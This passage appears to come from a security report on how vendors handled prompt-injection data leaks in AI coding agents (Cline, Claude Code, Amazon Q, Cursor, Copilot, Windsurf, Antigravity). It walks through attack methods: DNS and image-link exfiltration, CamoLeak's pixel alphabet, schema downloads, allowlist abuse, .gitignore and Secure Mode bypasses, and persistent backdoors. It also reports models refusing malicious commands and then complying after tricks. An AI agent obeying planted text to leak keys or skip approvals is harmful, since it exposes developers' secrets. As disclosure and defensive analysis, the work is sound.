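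Cline's announcement of that version, Baumann's *Cline v3.35*, doesn't explain the difference. It lists a new format for the model's tool calls, a redesigned menu for automatic approvals that mainly simplifies the layout, and temporary free access to another model, MiniMax M2. None of these adds a rule that ping needs approval. The new format or a change of model may have made Cline more cautious, or its developers may have made a fix without announcing it.

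The protection Mindgard saw was a model's refusal, which is weaker than a fixed rule. Another of Mindgard's attacks shows that the model's own safety label can be unreliable. Cline treats files in a project's `.clinerules` folder as additional standing instructions, and anyone who publishes a repository can include such a folder. Mindgard wrote a rule there telling the model to mark every command as needing no approval. The model then ran a command to download and start an unknown program, even though it had noted in its reasoning that the request looked malicious.

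This design may partly explain why Cline relied on its documentation in its response. Anthropic and AWS could find the faulty entry in a list, whereas Cline's engineers could see the leak as a model error that better models and more careful users should prevent. That reasoning isn't very convincing, because Cline could have added a short list of commands that always need approval, regardless of the model's output. Cline had also promised this kind of protection, at least in the instructions it gave the model.

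The long silence probably had more to do with how Cline handled reports generally. Cline also left Rehberger's May image-leak report untriaged for more than 90 days, according to Embrace The Red's *Cline*. In February 2026, after a researcher had waited more than five weeks for a response about a different flaw, Cline called its response time "unacceptable" and promised to triage reports promptly (adnanthekhan, *Clinejection*, 2026).

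Mindgard's retest therefore leaves the case unresolved. Cline's advisories on GitHub were still private when Mindgard published, so Cline had not told users which versions were vulnerable. In 2026, AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gave the DNS leak its own identifier and a description that closely follows Mindgard's.

### Users who don't update automatically

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 1.0.4 and distributed the fix through automatic updates. It also forced everyone on a version older than 1.0.24 to update, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The forced update reached people who had turned automatic updates off. By the time the CVE was published, Anthropic could say that no current user was affected.

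Some Amazon Q users were worse off. Companies often block automatic updates to test each version first, and without a security notice they have little reason to hurry. Rehberger's post about the DNS leak appeared in mid-August, about seven weeks before AWS's bulletin, so attackers could learn how the leak worked before companies that relied on AWS for security news heard about it. The code changes were visible even earlier, and an attacker could have read them to work out how AWS had fixed `find`, as Rehberger did.

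A company that followed AWS's July advice to update because of the access token would also have received the `find` fix without knowing it. It would still have needed the DNS fix released six days later.

The missing CVE also makes the Amazon Q flaws harder to detect. Large companies use scanners that compare the software on their machines with databases of known vulnerabilities. OSV lists the affected Claude Code package and the first fixed version in a format these scanners can read. A scanner that relies on CVE numbers will miss the Amazon Q flaws, so someone has to find AWS's bulletin and check the version by hand.

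The AWS bulletin is easy to misread. It lists Amazon Q Developer as affected by the `find` flaw below version 1.22.0, but that number refers to the language server, a component inside the extension. Rehberger says the extension itself was fixed in version 1.85, so someone with the vulnerable version 1.84 could compare it with 1.22.0 and conclude that they were safe. For Kiro, the bulletin lists version 0.1.42 both as affected and as the version with the fix.

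AWS responded more clearly to two later Amazon Q flaws. In *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, AWS gives each flaw a number and identifies the fixed language server as version 1.69.0. An AWS spokesperson also told SecurityWeek that users whose automatic updates are blocked should upgrade the plugin themselves.

Automatic updates also carry risks. In February 2026, adnanthekhan advised Cline's users to turn them off temporarily because an attacker might have stolen the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions. Later that month, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. A public notice also helps users in this situation, because they can weigh a known flaw in the old version against the risk of installing a new one.

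Updating also doesn't protect a key that has already leaked. A developer who used Claude Code or Amazon Q on an untrusted repository before the fix would need to replace any keys the agent could read, and a company could search its DNS logs for unusually long names. Neither Anthropic's advisory nor AWS's bulletin recommended either step. Both companies told users which version was safe, but a developer who had updated months earlier would have had no reason to suspect that an old key might have leaked.

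## Secrets sent when the editor loads a remote image or file

The DNS leaks required the agent to run a command, so an approval prompt could have stopped them. But an agent can also leak a key without running a command, by putting the key in the address of an image that the chat window then loads.

### How an image link carries a secret

Coding agents usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. When an answer contains an image link, the chat window requests the image from the server named in the link. A link can end with extra text, which websites use for things like search terms. Planted text can make the agent write an image link to the attacker's server with a key at the end. As with a DNS lookup, the request itself delivers the key, even if the server never sends an image back.

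The secrets can be sent without the developer clicking anything. Approval prompts usually don't prevent this, because they cover the agent's use of tools, and here the agent has only written text.

In Rehberger's test of Cline, the planted text made the agent open the .env file and then write the link. Embrace The Red advises Cline's users to require approval for file reads, but this doesn't protect secrets already in the conversation. Embrace The Red reports that Amp's model refused until Rehberger had it call its search tool in a roundabout way.

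Vendors had plenty of warning that loading a remote image or file could leak data. When the flaw was found in GitHub Copilot Chat in 2024, Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* listed five earlier cases, including ChatGPT and Google Bard. In May 2025 he added GitLab's chatbot to the list in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*. Windsurf and Google's Antigravity had the flaw too.

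### Cursor's diagrams

Vendors also have to block less obvious ways of loading an image. Cursor can draw diagrams from Mermaid, a text notation for describing them. A label in the diagram can contain an image, and Rehberger found that Cursor would load that image from any server.

Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes two demonstrations he gave Cursor's developers. In one, the agent searched the project for access keys and sent one out. In the other, it sent the "memories" that Cursor had stored about the developer. With some other image leaks, a developer might notice a long, strange address while the model is writing it, but Cursor showed only the finished diagram.

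Cursor's developers resolved the report within a week, on 7 July 2025, but didn't release the fix until version 1.3 on 29 July. That version didn't block every route, and Cursor closed the remaining ones in version 1.7.

MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) gives the first of the two CVEs for this leak a severity score of 4.4, while the second has 5.9. The scores differ only because the first rating assumes that the attacker already has high privileges and the second assumes none. The second assumption seems right, since someone can plant a comment in a public repository without an account on the victim's computer.

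Both ratings are also based on "high" attack complexity. With "low" complexity, the MITRE score of 5.9 would rise to 7.5, the same as for Claude Code's DNS leak. A company that quickly installs only "high" severity fixes would have updated Claude Code quickly and Cursor later, although both flaws could leak the same key.

### Why lists of trusted image servers failed

GitHub's first fix, in 2024, stopped Copilot Chat from loading images from untrusted domains. Images from trusted domains still load, but the fix works only if the software identifies those domains correctly and attackers cannot receive data through a trusted server.

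VS Code trusted several Microsoft and GitHub domains by default, but it checked addresses by comparing text patterns instead of working out which server an address belonged to. According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, an address on any server could pass if ".github.com" appeared later in it. FreeBSD's *vscode -- security feature bypass vulnerability* (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-21264 and dates its discovery to 13 May 2025.

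Microsoft reviewed everything that used the trusted list, not just the faulty comparison, according to its *VS Code* advisory. VS Code consulted the list before opening a link in the browser, letting the agent fetch a web page, or showing a remote image in the chat. Microsoft decided that the list was good enough only for opening links. From version 1.100.1, the chat no longer loads remote images, and the agent needs approval for each web address once per session.

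ChatGPT failed in the second way. Its list of acceptable image servers included a Microsoft domain on which anyone can rent storage. Willison notes that an attacker could rent storage there, turn on access logging and read the stolen data in the log.

### CamoLeak: a secret spelled out in pictures

An attacker could also get data out through GitHub's own server. Legit Security, the company behind the GitLab Duo report, found this flaw in June 2025 in Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. Its report *CamoLeak* rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10.

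GitHub's website lets the browser load images only from domains that GitHub owns. But many projects include outside images in their README files, so GitHub runs a proxy called Camo. When someone saves a README, GitHub replaces each outside image address with a Camo address that carries a cryptographic signature. Camo checks the signature, fetches the image and passes it on. An attacker who made Copilot write a new image address containing a secret would get nothing, because Copilot can't produce the signature.

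The researcher got around this by having GitHub sign a separate image address for every letter and symbol in advance. He put the whole set into the planted text, with instructions for Copilot to play a small game in which it spelled out the secret as a row of these images. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing. Camo then fetched the images from the researcher's server, and he could read the secret from the order of the requests. Copilot added a random number to each address so that Camo would not reuse a stored image when a letter came up twice.

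The planted text was in a hidden comment in a pull request. Anyone who opened the pull request and asked Copilot about it could become a victim, and Copilot could read every private repository that the victim could. In one demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. In another, it searched the victim's code for an Amazon access key and sent out what it found.

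GitHub turned image rendering off completely in Copilot Chat and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August 2025. It also blocked this use of Camo, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. News of the leak came out on 8 October, according to *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). Legit Security gives no CVE number. The lack of one matters less than it did for Amazon Q, because GitHub changed its own website and users had nothing to install.

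Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub both began with a list of trusted servers and later removed remote images from their chats. Developers probably lost little, because a coding assistant's answers are mostly text and code.

### Which vendors closed the image leak

| Product | Reported | Vendor's response | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 29 May 2025 | Closed a public reminder without discussing a fix | No confirmed fix |
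| Copilot Chat on GitHub | Found in June 2025 | Turned images off by 14 August | Fixed |
| Amp | 14 June 2025 | Fixed quickly, exact date unknown | Fixed |
| Cursor | 30 June 2025 | Fixed in version 1.3, then again in 1.7 | Fixed |
| Continue | 20 August 2025 | Asks before loading an outside image, from 21 August | Fixed |
| CodeGPT | 21 August 2025 | No answer | No confirmed fix |

Continue and CodeGPT both add a coding agent to VS Code, and the security company VerSprite reported nearly the same flaw to each within two days. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* reports that Continue's developers acknowledged the flaw and released a fix in a test version the day after the report. The new version asks the user about images and restricts which files the agent can read. VerSprite repeated the attack and found that it no longer worked.

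CodeGPT's developers didn't reply, although VerSprite emailed them and contacted several administrators of CodeGPT's Discord server. VerSprite then tested the version released on 27 August, in case the developers had fixed the flaw quietly, and it still leaked. Six days is a short time for a repair, so the lack of a reply is better evidence about CodeGPT than the lack of a fix. VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak* describes the flaw as unpatched, but it covers only those August 2025 versions, and it is unclear whether a later version closed the leak.

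Cline had much longer to respond. Rehberger reported the image leak and other flaws through GitHub's private reporting page, but nobody seemed to be reading the reports. After 35 days, someone pointed this out in a public issue on Cline's GitHub page. Cline closed the issue the same day but still didn't discuss the flaws with Rehberger. He published after more than 90 days and left out the core of his attack text because it still worked. Cline was also slow to answer Mindgard's DNS report that autumn.

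There is no good evidence that Cline has since fixed the image leak. Embrace The Red still describes it as open. Neither of the two entries in CVELogic's *cline CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* is for this flaw. Releasebot's *Cline Release Notes* for late September to November 2026 mention security updates to two software libraries but no change to remote images. Cline could have fixed the leak unannounced in the year before that. It has at least published a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, so researchers now have an official place to send reports.

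Willison's point about usefulness doesn't explain the Cline or CodeGPT cases. To fix the problem, Continue only had to ask users before loading each remote image. Rehberger had suggested that Cline do the same or not show such images at all. A lack of staff to handle reports seems a more likely cause, and Rehberger recommended that Cline assign someone to security.

Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors, responded differently to the same leak in 2026, by disabling its AI features in any folder the user hasn't marked as trusted, starting with version 1.71.0. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50688 · Eclipse Foundation · Eclipse Theia* (2026) describes this as mitigating the documented attack, but doesn't mention any limit on loading remote images. If the chat still loads them, planted text from outside a trusted folder, such as on a web page, could leak a developer's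 key.

### JSON files that make the editor fetch something

An attacker can obtain secrets without using the chat window. Developers keep many settings in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A JSON file can name a schema, a second file that describes what the first may contain. The editor uses the schema to suggest entries and mark mistakes, and downloads it automatically if it is on a web server.

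Planted text can make the agent write a JSON file whose schema address contains a secret. The editor then requests that address, which sends the secret to the attacker's server, as loading an image would. Many agents write files inside the project without asking, and with those the developer never sees a prompt.

NVD's *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* describes the flaw, which Cursor fixed in version 0.51.0 by turning these schema downloads off by default. The fix also stopped Cursor from giving suggestions and checking for mistakes in some of the most common files in web development, such as `package.json`, which lists the other software a project needs. In *Add setting json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains*, a user complained of having to choose between these features and security. VS Code lets users name the servers from which it may download schemas, but Cursor didn't yet have that setting.

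In another forum thread, *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a Cursor employee told a user that anyone who turns the downloads back on accepts the risk, and suggested doing so only in trusted projects. The user objected that the agent can read files anywhere on the machine, so an attack in one trusted project could leak secrets from all the others. The employee agreed and said the proper solution was a list of trusted servers, but couldn't give a date for it.

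The suggested workaround has another weakness. Its per-project setting is stored in a file inside the project, so an agent that can edit the file could presumably turn the downloads back on for an attacker. Cursor's ability to edit such files was a separate flaw, CVE-2025-54130.

### IDEsaster: the same attacks on many editors

Cursor was one of many products with the schema leak. Ari Marzouk, who had also found the Copilot settings flaw independently of Rehberger, spent six months testing coding agents and the editors they work in. In December 2025 he published more than 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVEs, under the name IDEsaster (an IDE is a code editor with built-in programming tools). The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, according to The Hacker News.

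BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster* counts more than ten products and reports that all of them were vulnerable. A product counts as vulnerable if one attack works, so they weren't necessarily equally unsafe. Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs* mentions that Marzouk works for Microsoft, and several rival products are built on Microsoft's VS Code. He doesn't seem to have favoured his employer, since Copilot was vulnerable to all three attacks in the table below.

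The first attack is the schema leak. The second changes the setting that tells the editor where to find a helper program, such as a PHP checker, so that the editor runs the attacker's program instead. The third achieves a similar result through the file that describes a multi-folder workspace. The second and third work only if the agent can write files without approval, but that was the default for files inside the project.

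| Product | Schema leak | Editor settings | Workspace file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150 | CVE-2025-54130 | CVE-2025-61590 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097 | CVE-2025-53536 | CVE-2025-58372 |
| GitHub Copilot | Affected, no CVE | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-64660 |
| Junie | CVE-2025-58335 | – | – |
| Zed | – | CVE-2025-55012 | – |
| Kiro | Affected, no CVE | – | – |
| Claude Code | Security warning | Security warning | – |

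These are ten of the 24 CVEs. A dash means The Hacker News doesn't list the product for that attack, but the product may still have been vulnerable.

Cursor and Microsoft clearly changed their software. Cursor turned off schema downloads. Microsoft fixed the Copilot settings flaw in August 2025 and at some point added a list of trusted schema servers to VS Code. Microsoft's schema change came without a CVE for Copilot, so the lack of a CVE doesn't show that a vendor did nothing.

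Roo Code, JetBrains (the maker of Junie) and Zed have CVEs for their flaws, which usually means that the vendor has released a fix, but one of Cline's two CVEs, for an unrelated flaw in 2026, came out when no patch was available. A number in the first column may also refer to only part of the attack. In some products, the agent read the secret with a faulty search tool, which a vendor could fix without changing the schema download.

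AWS published a security advisory in response to the research, but Kiro's schema leak has no CVE. For Claude Code, Anthropic added a warning to its documentation instead of changing the program. Windsurf and Cline are on the list of affected products without a CVE, a fix or a warning for any of the three attacks. Marzouk also found other flaws, so either vendor may have fixed something the list doesn't cover.

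Anthropic takes a similar approach to another network risk. On Claude Code's security page, it warns that turning on WebDAV, an old system for opening files on remote servers, may let Claude Code contact other computers without going through its permission system. It also recommends checking proposed changes to important files and running scripts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the developer's own. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't protect developers who never read the page.

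### Who is responsible for the download

Marzouk told The Hacker News that the makers of these products "effectively ignore the base software" in their threat models. They assume an editor's old features are safe because nobody has had trouble with them for years. Downloading a schema was fairly safe while developers wrote their own JSON files, but it became dangerous once an agent could write those files on a stranger's instructions.

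Three companies may each have a reasonable excuse for the schema leak. The editor's maker can point out that the editor only downloaded a file that the project referenced. The maker of the extension (an add-on that puts the agent into the editor) can answer that writing JSON files is ordinary work for a coding agent. The model's maker can say that the model only produced text and never contacted a server. All three would be right about their own part, even though the key had leaked.

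Tenable, a security company, reported that file names could carry planted instructions into Copilot Chat. The vendor declined to fix this because it believed that VS Code's trust dialog, Workspace Trust, should deal with the problem. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* adds that the victim also had to approve some actions by mistake, which makes the refusal easier to defend than it would have been for CamoLeak, where the victim only had to ask a question.

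Tenable also had trouble finding out who was responsible for Copilot Chat. It first wrote to GitHub on 9 July 2025, but GitHub insisted on receiving reports through HackerOne, which Tenable couldn't use. In August, Tenable noticed that the product's newly published source code came with instructions to report flaws to Microsoft instead.

It is much clearer who should fix the image leak. Continue's developers could make the extension ask users before loading each external image, without waiting for Microsoft to change VS Code. Cline and CodeGPT are also extensions, so their developers could presumably have done the same.

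The editor downloads schemas, so an extension's maker has less control over those downloads. Cursor's developers make both the agent and the editor, so they could change the default. Claude Code often runs alongside another company's editor, which may be why Anthropic chose a warning. Anthropic could still have made Claude Code ask before writing a file that names a schema on an unfamiliar server. Control over the editor doesn't explain every outcome, since AWS makes both Kiro's agent and its editor but issued no CVE.

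Marzouk proposes that vendors consider how an attacker could misuse a product's existing features once it includes an agent, a principle he calls "Secure for AI". Microsoft did some of this in May 2025, when a faulty address check led it to review every use of VS Code's trusted list. It found three uses, but schema downloads weren't among them, apparently because VS Code made those requests without checking the list. To find them, Microsoft would have had to look for every feature that contacts a server, including those that had never had a security check.

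## The same flaws in Windsurf and Google Antigravity

Windsurf and Google's Antigravity are code editors with a built-in agent, so each maker controls both the agent and the editor features an attacker can misuse. In 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's code, which it used to build Antigravity, released on 18 November. Rehberger had told Windsurf about several data leaks in its editor that May. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that he checked Antigravity for the same leaks and found them.

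### Two outbound channels in Windsurf

Windsurf's agent has a tool, `read_url_content`, that fetches web pages. The agent could use it on any address without an approval prompt, so planted text could make the agent leak a key from the .env file by including it in the address it fetched. Windsurf also had the image leak found in Cursor, Amp and Cline, because its chat window loaded images from any server.

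According to the list at Embrace the Red, one of Rehberger's August posts on Windsurf is about a leak that persists in the agent's memory, the notes it keeps for later conversations. Closing the file that contained the planted text doesn't end this kind of attack.

Tenable found in July 2025 that the planted text could be in a file's name (CVE-2025-36730). Windsurf added file names to the user's prompt, so the agent received the instruction before anyone had opened the file. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a test in which the user only asked for help getting started with a project. The agent read the oddly named file, followed the instructions inside and fetched a page on an outside server. The page's address had placeholders for the user's name, the text of the open file and the contents of the project folder.

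HiddenLayer, another AI security company, hid its instructions in a comment in a README file. The agent searched the whole project for keys, put what it found into a web address and opened the page with its web tool. HiddenLayer also instructed the agent to include an image with the same address in its final answer, so the attack would probably have worked even if Windsurf had blocked one of these two channels. *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025), HiddenLayer's report, adds that the leak worked with automatic execution turned off, presumably because Windsurf didn't count fetching a page as running a command.

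| Researcher | Reported | Published | Windsurf's response by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger | May 2025 | August 2025 | No confirmed fix |
| Tenable | 15 July 2025 | 14 October 2025 | Still considering a solution |
| HiddenLayer | 1 August 2025 | 17 October 2025 | No answer |

Tenable had to write twice before Windsurf replied on 23 July. Windsurf asked for the report to go through HackerOne, which Tenable couldn't use, and then agreed to continue by email. On 18 August it told Tenable that the bug was in its priority queue. On 5 September it was still thinking about a solution and believed that some existing features reduced the risk. The same day, Tenable suggested that Windsurf require approval for `read_url_content`. Tenable's timeline shows no reply to that suggestion or to two reminders in October. Tenable published 91 days after its first email.

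HiddenLayer emailed Windsurf on 1 August and again on 14 August, and published after 77 days without a response. Windsurf was answering Tenable in those same weeks, so it was reading at least some reports. It may have regarded HiddenLayer's report as a duplicate without saying so, or the report may never have reached the right person. In October, OX Security told Windsurf and Cursor that their editors contained an outdated version of Chromium, the browser software they run on. Cursor replied that the demonstrated crash was out of scope, and Windsurf again had not replied when OX Security published.

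Tenable and HiddenLayer scored their findings very differently, although in both attacks the agent fetched a URL containing private data. Tenable rated the flaw it found 4.6 (medium) under CVSS version 4, while HiddenLayer rated its finding 7.5 (high) under version 3. Most of the difference comes from the companies' assumptions. Tenable treated the attack as local and rated the loss of confidentiality as low, which seems too lenient for a leak that could include source code. HiddenLayer assumed that the attack requires no action from the victim, but someone has to ask the agent to process the README.

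Windsurf had another flaw that could make either leak worse. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62353* (2025) describes a fault in all versions of the editor that let an attacker read and write files outside the current project, including through indirect prompt injection. An attacker could therefore use text planted in one project to read a key stored in another.

### A trust dialog with one useful answer

The existing protection Windsurf meant was Workspace Trust, the trust dialog it took over from VS Code. If a developer clicks "No", the AI chat isn't available in that folder, so Tenable's attack can't begin.

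Tenable answered that this "effectively prevents AI coding assistant from functioning as an AI coding assistant". People install Windsurf for the agent, so almost everyone will click "Yes", whether or not they have considered who wrote the files. VS Code introduced the dialog for an ordinary editor, where developers can decline and still do most of their work.

The reply had some merit in Tenable's case, because the malicious file was in the folder and a developer who refused to trust strangers' projects would have been safe from it. But the dialog covers only trust in the people who wrote the folder's files. An agent also reads web pages and support tickets, and instructions on a page it looked up could make it leak a key even if the developer wrote every file in the project. An approval prompt before the agent opened each unfamiliar web address would have covered both situations and left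 the agent usable in folders the developer doesn't trust.

Microsoft had already added such a prompt to VS Code's own agent in May 2025. Windsurf and Antigravity are both built on VS Code, but each has its own agent and chat, so Microsoft's fix evidently didn't protect them.

### What Antigravity inherited

Rehberger tested Antigravity in its first week and quickly got one of his old image demonstrations for Windsurf working there. The `read_url_content` tool also still sent the contents of the .env file to an outside server without user approval.

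Rehberger also showed three weaknesses that made a leak easier or more harmful. Antigravity's default setting let the model decide whether a terminal command was safe enough to run without approval. The agent also followed invisible instructions, as Google's Jules had, and it never asked for approval before using a tool from an MCP server. In one demonstration, he put invisible instructions in a ticket in Linear, a service for tracking work. When the developer brought the ticket into the chat, the agent ran the attacker's program.

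To show that the default command setting was dangerous, Rehberger had to make the agent download and run a script from a stranger's server. His usual demonstration, opening Calculator, wasn't enough because it is harmless, and a model that allows it has arguably judged correctly. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both refused to run the script at first, but complied after he found the right tricks.

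Google could have known about these flaws, because Rehberger's Windsurf posts had been public for about three months when Antigravity was released. He guessed that Google's security team was "caught a bit off guard" by the release. A licence to copy code also doesn't include later fixes, so Google and Windsurf each had to fix their own copy, and anyone who found a flaw in one had to think to report it to the other. Tenable's CVE lists only Windsurf as affected, so a company that used Antigravity would have had no reason to look at it.

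### PromptArmor's route through the browser agent

Antigravity's agent can start a browser subagent, a second agent that controls a web browser, mainly to look at the application the first agent is building. This browser was a particularly good way for an attacker to send data out.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that begins when a developer gives Antigravity the address of an online guide to accounting software. The page contains instructions, in one-point type halfway down, to collect keys and code. Gemini tried to read the project's .env file but couldn't, because the file was listed in .gitignore, which names files that developers keep out of their shared code. Antigravity's default settings blocked the agent from reading any file listed there. Gemini then printed the file with a terminal command, added the contents to a web address, and had the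 browser subagent open that address.

ndevtk (2026), in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, got around the same protection differently, by asking the agent to empty the .gitignore file first. In both cases Google had restricted one tool and left the agent another that did the same job.

The browser subagent's allowlist should have stopped the last step of PromptArmor's attack, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. This resembles the huggingface.co entry in Claude Code's allowlist, which was assigned a CVE. Removing webhook.site from the default list would have barely inconvenienced developers.

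PromptArmor used the settings that Antigravity recommends to new users, with browser tools turned on. It found three more leaks that didn't need the browser. A developer watching the agent could have noticed any of them, but PromptArmor thought this unlikely because one of Antigravity's main selling points is a screen for running several agents at once and checking on them later.

PromptArmor never reported its findings to Google. Antigravity showed new users a warning about data exfiltration when they first opened it, and PromptArmor took this to mean that Google already knew of the risk. Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025) quotes the terms of use, which disclose "certain security limitations", including data exfiltration and unauthorised code execution.

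### Google's list of known issues

Google began listing Antigravity's flaws publicly on its site for bug hunters within a week of the launch, after the first reports arrived. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reproduces the list as it was worded on 25 November 2025, when it had two entries.

In its entry on data exfiltration, Google wrote that planted text can make the agent leak files from the user's computer through images, tools "or by other means". It added that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". The entry is not limited to particular settings, so it applies however carefully the developer has configured the program.

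The entry on code execution is narrower. It covers planted text that makes the agent run commands, but only if the developer allows automatic execution, either at the model's discretion (the default) or always. If automatic execution is off, Google asks researchers to report the attack. ndevtk still quoted that clause on a page published in March 2026.

A developer who turned off automatic commands could therefore expect Google to treat a bypass of that setting as a flaw, but no developer had the same assurance about a leaked key. HiddenLayer's Windsurf attack, which worked with automatic execution off, would have fallen under the first entry if someone had reported it in Antigravity.

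Both entries also leave out the browser agent. Willison (2025) described the known issues as attacks through the browser agent, but the list that Mindgard copied does not include it. If Mindgard's copy is accurate, PromptArmor had found a leak that Google had not excluded in advance, and the leak might have been worth reporting after all.

Google promised fixes in both entries but gave no dates. According to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*, Google invited further reports and said its teams would publish updates as the fixes came out. Google's program pays only for the first report of a flaw, so repeat reports of a listed issue earn nothing.

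### Known, intended and being fixed

Google's replies to individual researchers didn't fit well with this promise to work on a fix. Willison noted that P1njc70r, who had reported the image leak independently of Rehberger, said Google had flagged it as intended behaviour.

Mindgard's report of a different attack got the same label. Developers can put rules for the agent in a project's files, and Antigravity's standing instructions require the model to follow such rules without exception. Mindgard wrote a rule that made the agent copy a file from the project into Antigravity's own settings folder when the developer typed "hi". The copied file defined an MCP server with a command that Antigravity then ran every time it started, even with no project open. Uninstalling and reinstalling the editor didn't remove the file.

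Mindgard reported the flaw on 19 November, one day after the launch. Two days later, Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the issue and linking to the list. Mindgard objected that neither entry on the list covered the flaw. The attack planted a lasting backdoor and worked with automatic execution off, the setting for which Google had invited reports. Google reopened the case that day. On 25 November, after Mindgard had published, Google passed the bug to the product team but thought it was probably not severe enough for a reward.

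Also on 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the data exfiltration entry. The entry had mentioned only leaks through Markdown, and Google added "tool invocation" and "or by other means" without telling Mindgard. The additions cover the `read_url_content` leak that Rehberger published that same day, but they still don't describe a backdoor, so the change doesn't look like an attempt to dismiss Mindgard's report. Google may simply have been updating the list as reports came in. Even so, a researcher whose report Google rejects by pointing to the list needs to know what it contained on the day they reported.

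The labels may contradict each other only because "intended behaviour" was the closest available status for a report that Google wouldn't track separately. Google's reply to Mindgard reads like a standard message. The label still mattered to outsiders, because their decision about whether to keep using Antigravity depends on whether Google is fixing the problem or considers it part of how the product works.

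### The Secure Mode bypass that Google paid for

Google handled a flaw in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, quite differently. Pillar Security, a company that tests AI agents, reported the flaw in January 2026. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) describes Secure Mode as running all commands in a sandbox, limiting network access and preventing the agent from writing outside the project folder.

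Antigravity's agent has a tool for finding files by name, which passes the search text to a separate program. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that Antigravity didn't check this text. If the text began with a hyphen, the program treated it as an option instead of a file name, and one of its options runs another program on every file found. The agent could also create files without asking, so planted text could make it save a small script and then run it by searching for it.

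Secure Mode didn't prevent this, because its restrictions applied to terminal commands and Antigravity classed the file search as a built-in tool. The attack also worked with automatic execution off.

Lisichkin dates the report to 7 January, one day later than CyberScoop does. Google accepted it on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. Counting from 7 January, the fix took 52 days, a little longer than Microsoft took to fix the Copilot settings flaw.

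### What separated the paid flaw from the listed ones

The setting explains much of Google's response. Google had excluded attacks that worked while the model was free to run commands, but had asked for reports of attacks that worked when it wasn't. Pillar's attack belonged to the second group and defeated a mode that Google offers specifically for cautious users. Anthropic accepted the report of the DNS leak in Claude Code by the same reasoning.

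The flaw was also easy to repair. Lisichkin traced it to a missing check on the search text and a missing marker that would have stopped the search program from treating that text as a command-line option. Programmers knew how to prevent such mistakes long before language models existed. Google could fix this one without making Gemini better at recognising planted instructions.

Ease of repair can't be the whole explanation, because the listed image leak was easy to repair too. Continue's developers added a prompt for outside images within a day, and Rehberger called Antigravity's problems "relatively simple bug fixes". But the image leak didn't involve a broken promise, because Google had never promised to keep the agent's answers from contacting other servers.

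Google's response to Mindgard's backdoor is harder to explain. Like Pillar's flaw, the backdoor worked at the strictest settings then available and with automatic execution off. It also bypassed a setting that was supposed to keep the agent from touching files outside the project. By the standard applied to Pillar's flaw, Google should have welcomed the report, but it first closed the report and then doubted that it deserved a reward. One difference is that the agent in Mindgard's attack was following a project's rules, as it is meant to, so a quick reader could mistake the attack for normal behaviour, whereas the file search in Pillar's attack was clearly not meant to run programs. Google may also have closed the report by mistake in a busy week, since it reversed the decision within hours.

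Google's responses to other reports suggest that it also considers whether an attack is local and how hard it is to carry out. Lumia Security's *The Space Race* describes a flaw that Google dismissed under its policy of ignoring local attacks, because an attacker would already need a program running on the victim's machine. Google paid Lumia for reporting a different flaw and fixed it in January 2026, without a CVE. Pillar later reported two more ways around Antigravity's protections. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google classified both as valid vulnerabilities in July 2026, lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit, and didn't patch them. Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws found in the same research.

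Google accepted a report because it showed a broken promise, but still weighed how likely an attack was before it changed the product.

### Is a list of known issues good for users?

The best argument for Google's list is that anyone who read the page in November 2025 could learn that Antigravity might leak their files, whereas Windsurf published nothing for months and its users heard about the same leaks from outside researchers. The list also let researchers publish sooner. Rehberger didn't have to wait 90 days because Google had already made the problem public. He published a week after Antigravity's launch and left out the working attack text.

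The list also saves work. Rehberger and P1njc70r reported the same image leak within days of each other, and others would surely have followed. Each duplicate takes time that someone could spend examining a new flaw, and researchers who check the list first don't waste time on reports that can't earn anything.

Listing the flaws doesn't protect users until the fixes arrive, and many users won't know they are at risk, because Google put the list on a site for bug hunters, where an ordinary developer has no reason to look. The warning at first launch reached more people, but the same setup process recommended letting the agent decide when to ask for approval. Developers who read that keys might leak and are then advised to accept the default settings will probably accept them. The entries that Mindgard copied also don't include affected versions or a target date, so a company can't tell when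 it would be safe to start using the program.

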